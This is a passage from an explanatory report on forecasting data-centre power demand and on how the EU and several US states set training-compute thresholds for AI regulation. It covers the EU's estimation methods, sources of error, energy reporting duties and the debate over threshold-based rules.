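Utilities need to forecast demand from their own customers rather than the world total, and they often rely on developers' requests to connect new data centres. A developer can ask several utilities to connect the same project and build wherever power is available first. If three utilities each add the same one-gigawatt project to their forecasts, the combined forecast rises by three gigawatts, although the developer will build only one. Outsiders cannot tell how many requests are duplicates, because utilities usually keep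 the details confidential.

Some announced data centre projects never go ahead, and the ones that do often use less power than they requested. The IEA notes that data centres tend to request oversized grid connections at first and fill up with servers gradually. Using satellite tracking, it has found that only about a fifth of US data centre projects that plan to generate their own power from gas have started clearing land or building. EPRI assumes that only some announced projects will be finished, which is one reason its range for 2030 is wide. Mytton regards announcements as a noisy signal of where developers want power.

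Statements from AI companies need the same care. Tanner and colleagues write that developers' own figures corroborate the forecasts, and cite Anthropic's projection that the US AI industry will need 50 gigawatts of new capacity by 2028. That capacity would supply 438 TWh if it ran at full power all year, more than the IEA projects for all US data centres in 2030, but actual use would be lower. Anthropic also presented the figure as what the US needs to keep its lead in AI, so it is more a goal than a forecast.

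If a utility overestimates local demand and builds power lines and plants for data centres that never arrive, its other customers may have to pay for them. If it underestimates demand and builds too little, new homes and businesses may have to wait for a connection. Mytton and Ashtine describe housing projects in west London that faced delays into the late 2020s because data centres had unexpectedly taken as much power as tens of thousands of homes.

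## Compute thresholds and energy reporting in law

Some laws depend on the same quantities as these estimates. The European Union and three US states use a compute threshold, a cut-off for the amount of computation used to train a model, to help decide which AI developers have extra safety duties. The EU also requires developers to document a model's energy use, which they may estimate.

### The thresholds in December 2026

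| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10²³ | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |
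| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Signed in July 2026, main duties from January 2028 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the EU's lower threshold, which marks roughly where a model becomes "general-purpose". Developers of such models must document them and have a copyright policy. The AI Act itself sets the threshold of 10²⁵, which is about 32 times GPT-3's computation and a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

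Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order, but state legislators kept the number. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The Illinois General Assembly's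 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same wording. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October, still lists only these three states.

The state laws also have a revenue test. California's law requires every developer above 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Its revenue test adds further duties for large companies, such as publishing a safety framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of these laws, mistakenly describes the California law as covering only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

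Some policy documents also get the unit wrong. The laws set thresholds for the total number of floating-point operations, but CSIS and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) both define them in operations per second, which is a speed. Reaching 10²⁶ operations per second would take about 100 billion Nvidia H100 chips.

The federal government has no compute threshold of its own. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme that uses a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities to determine which ones it covers (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). A Senate draft bill from September would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

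### How the EU expects developers to estimate computation

The Commission's guidelines describe two methods. A developer can start from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Or it can start from the model's architecture:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's researchers used essentially the second formula for GPT-3. The Commission accepts any method, as long as the developer's best judgement is that the result is within 30% of the true amount. The developer must document its assumptions and count every operation equally, whatever the number format.

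Developers plan their use of chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts. A developer that expects to pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. A developer with a lower estimate must keep tracking the total, because the Commission treats all the developer's later work on the model as part of the same model. A model can therefore cross the threshold after its release.

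As a general rule, developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what to include and what to leave out:

| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| Any training that updates the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model's abilities and safety |
| Generating artificial training text that is not public, including text the developer discards | Generating artificial training text that is public |
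| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate (distillation) |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The much shorter California and Illinois definitions count the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) and other "material modifications" to an earlier model. They do not mention artificial training text, so the same model could have different compute totals under EU and California law.

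### Known estimation errors under these rules

Anthony and colleagues assumed that GPT-3's chips ran at peak speed, so they underestimated its training hours and energy use. An official who knew the hours and made the same assumption would instead overestimate the computation. GPT-3's 3.55 million chip-hours would give 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the true figure. Assuming 50% utilisation would give 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP, still 2.5 times too high.

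The assumed utilisation can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. In one of the European Commission's own examples, an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates about 10²³ FLOP, right at the lower threshold. At 30%, the low end of the range that Epoch AI considers typical, the result would be 6.5 × 10²², below the threshold.

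The architecture formula can overestimate compute when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Google's GLaM used 8%, so counting all of them would make the estimate about 12 times too high. The Commission limits the formula to certain models that use all their parameters, but an outsider may not know whether a commercial model is one of them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, also found compute hard to estimate for complex architectures and called for standard methods.

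The two formulas can also give different answers for the same run because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. The Commission lets developers exclude these repeated calculations. The architecture formula excludes them automatically, while the hardware formula counts them unless the developer subtracts them or uses a utilisation figure that already excludes them.

Mistaking small trial models for full-sized ones accounted for a factor of 18.7 in the 88-fold error of 2019, and that factor is larger than the gap between the EU and US thresholds. It is also unclear whether the rules would count an architecture search. The Commission excludes computation that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", but in Google's search a program did the learning. That search was too small for this to matter, but a much larger one could push a model over a threshold.

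The EU rules mostly require experiments to be left out of the compute counted towards the threshold, but leaving them out of an estimate of total energy use is a serious error. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI's total research spending was about ten times the cost of its final training runs. Most of that difference would not count towards the threshold, so a figure that follows the law can greatly understate the environmental footprint.

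Artificial training text is the main exception. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used 1.49 million GPU-hours on final training runs and 4.9 million on generating text. The hours spent generating text count only if the text is private, and including them would multiply the GPU-hours by 4.3. The increase in FLOP would probably be smaller, because chips reach a lower share of their peak speed when generating text. With similar chips, at 10% utilisation for generation and 40% for training, total FLOP would rise by about 80%.

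Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Suppose a model's first training run takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer later adds 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold. An outsider who estimated the total by multiplying the model's size by the length of its training text would miss the reinforcement learning and place the model below the threshold.

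### A model estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose an outsider believes that a company trained a model on 6,500 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The hardware formula gives:

6,500 × 7.78 million seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 = 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is twice the EU threshold. But the outsider had to guess every input except the chip's peak speed, so the true figure could plausibly be three times higher or lower:

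| Case | Chips | Days | Utilisation | FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,500 | 60 | 20% | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Central | 6,500 | 90 | 40% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| High | 15,600 | 90 | 50% | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The outsider can be fairly sure that the model is below the American threshold of 10²⁶, but not whether it is above the European threshold of 10²⁵. If there is a 90% chance that the true figure is within the threefold range, and it is equally likely to be above or below the estimate, there is about an 85% chance that the model is over the European threshold. That is strong enough evidence for a news article, but weak evidence for imposing a fine.

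The developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and can measure their speed. If its own estimate is also 2.0 × 10²⁵, the 30% margin gives a range of 1.4 to 2.6 × 10²⁵, entirely above the threshold. With that margin, a developer would be in doubt only if its estimate lay between about 0.8 and 1.4 × 10²⁵. An outsider with a threefold margin would be in doubt if their estimate lay between 0.33 and 3 × 10²⁵.

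For some well-known models, outside estimates are uncertain by much more than a factor of three. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and notes that figures for such commercial models are outside estimates. Epoch AI gives its own GPT-4 figure an error band of a factor of 31 in either direction. Applied to 2.2 × 10²⁵, that band runs from 7 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes both the European and the American thresholds.

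A single disclosed figure can be enough to show which compute thresholds a model exceeds. Meta published the chip-hours for its Llama 3.1 models, and the largest model's share of the emissions suggests that it used about 30.8 million of them. H100 chips running at peak speed could do 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The model's training compute was therefore above 10²⁵ FLOP if utilisation was more than 9%, and below 10²⁶ FLOP if it was less than 91%. Both conditions almost certainly held, so anyone can classify the model without knowing its exact utilisation.

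The EU rules require some outsiders to estimate a model's training compute. A company that modifies someone else's model can take on the original developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the Commission lets it use a third of the relevant threshold instead.

### Estimating computation from energy

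Energy offers another way to check a developer's figure. Dividing GPT-3's computation by its energy use gives:

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 4.63 × 10¹² joules = 6.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule

Newer models get far more computation from each joule:

| Model | FLOP | Energy (MWh) | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1,287 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Apertus (2025), chips only | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | 5,000 | 3.7 × 10¹¹ |
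| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 310,000 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ |

Estimating a training run's computation from its energy use requires a ratio of energy to computation that matches the hardware. A run that reaches 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 41,000 MWh at GPT-3's ratio and about 6,200 MWh at Grok 4's. Applying GPT-3's ratio to Grok 4's energy use would give only 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the state threshold, although Epoch AI's estimate is five times that threshold. The Grok 4 ratio is weak evidence, because its energy and computation figures are both outside estimates that may share the same errors.

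Energy use is better evidence that a model is below a compute threshold than that it has crossed one. An H100 and its share of the data centre use about 1,260 watts in Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate. At its peak speed in the usual 16-bit number format, the chip would do at most 7.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, so reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take at least 3,500 MWh. The less precise 8-bit format doubles the peak speed and lowers the minimum to about 1,770 MWh. A metered total well below that would be strong evidence that the model is under the threshold.

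An energy total that is high for the reported computation is harder to interpret. If a developer reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP but its H100s used 20,000 MWh, then at 1,260 watts per chip they would have run at only 14% of their peak speed. That is possible, since GPT-3's chips ran at about 20%, but the Commission would have good reason to ask for the logs. Because a chip's power changes much less than its utilisation, metered energy is a good guide to chip-hours but a poorer one to computation.

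### Forecasts of how many models would pass

Regulators also need to know how many models a threshold will cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated the computing power that would be available for AI and divided it among large and small models following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. It gave ranges for the number of models covered by the end of 2028. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites another projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

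CSIS took its count from Epoch AI's list in May 2026. Three models were above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5), and around 15 were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶:

| Threshold | Forecast for the end of 2028 | Known in May 2026 | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 103 to 306 | about 18 | 2.0 to 3.0 times |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 to 148 | 3 | 2.8 to 4.5 times |

The forecasts for 2028 could still come true. The projection of 30 models by 2027 looks less likely, because the known total would have to grow tenfold by the end of that year.

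However, the count may reflect what developers disclose more than what they train. All three models listed above 10²⁶ came out in 2025. Companies have released more capable models since then, and the computation used in the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year, so at least one later model has probably passed 10²⁶ without its developer disclosing enough for Epoch AI to list it. Similarly, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes its middle projections as closer to a lower bound because the database it used includes only notable models.

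The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. Such a list would be a better test of the forecasts for the 10²⁵ threshold, because developers have to notify the Commission even if they tell the public nothing. It would not be an exact count of models above the threshold, because the Commission can add smaller models and developers can argue that a larger one poses no systemic risk.

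### Energy reporting duties

Annex XI of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to include the computation used in training and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption" in their technical documentation. A developer that does not know the energy use may estimate it from the computing resources used. Developers who fill in the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice are asked to give the training energy in MWh and the method used to obtain it.

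A developer can therefore comply by calculating its energy use instead of metering it. The figure may be quite accurate if the developer knows which chips it used, for how long and at what average power. But if the developer multiplied the FLOP count by a standard amount of energy per operation, the Commission could not use the figure to check the FLOP count, because any error in the count would carry over to the energy.

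The public does not see this documentation. Developers have to give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities only on request, and developers of free, open-source models do not have to prepare it unless the model has systemic risk. Developers published the energy figures for models such as BLOOM, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 voluntarily.

A separate 2024 EU regulation requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a European database every year. They report total electricity use and the amount used by computing equipment separately, so officials can calculate a site's PUE. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts. The EU publishes national and EU-wide totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

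Even an official with access to the site figures would often learn little about a model, because one building may host training, chatbots and ordinary cloud services. The figures would be most useful for a site that did little except train one model, where a yearly total would set an upper limit on the run's energy and therefore on its computation.

The three US states require less. California's transparency report must include a website, contact details, a release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and the Illinois bill lists the same items. Neither list includes energy or computation, so a developer in California can publish a complete report without disclosing the amount of computation that made it subject to the law.

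### For and against thresholds based on estimates

The main argument for compute thresholds is that developers can estimate computation fairly easily, even before training starts, when there is no model to test. Computation combines a model's size and the amount of training text in one number, though the Commission considers it an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends using it mainly as a first filter, to pick out models for closer evaluation.

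Developers classify their own models, so the large errors in outsiders' estimates do not undermine compute thresholds. A 30% error is small compared with the growth of the largest training runs, whose compute increases fivefold a year and so rises by 30% in about two months. A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold can also try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, but it has to provide the evidence.

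A stronger objection is that the cost of a fixed number of FLOP falls over time. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. At first, the two tests described roughly the same models. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection that the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The dollar test would then have excluded models that met the FLOP test.

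Thresholds can also miss capable models. A small model that learns from a larger one may gain many of its abilities, but the EU rules do not count the larger model's training compute toward the small model's total. The Commission can add such a model to the systemic-risk category, while the state laws give regulators no equivalent power. LawAI warned California's policy advisers that a threshold can cover too much, too little or both, and that legislators tend to leave out ways of updating it. The final California law requires a state agency to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

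That yearly review must also consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered, which is the hardest part of any compute threshold. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission demand a developer's records. Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, but a company that wrongly places itself below 10²⁶ operations would not hire an auditor.

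Revenue is easier to check because companies already keep accounts. New York originally used computing costs to decide which developers counted as large, then switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models rather than individual models, an approach American law often takes in finance and insurance. A revenue test alone would miss a new company that had raised billions for chips but sold very little, which is one reason to keep a compute test for the basic duties.

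Testing what models can do avoids the problem of estimating computation. But testing has to wait until there is a model to test, and the results depend on how well the testers bring out its abilities. The benchmarks under the June 2026 federal order are also classified, so decisions based on them are even harder for outsiders to check than a FLOP count.
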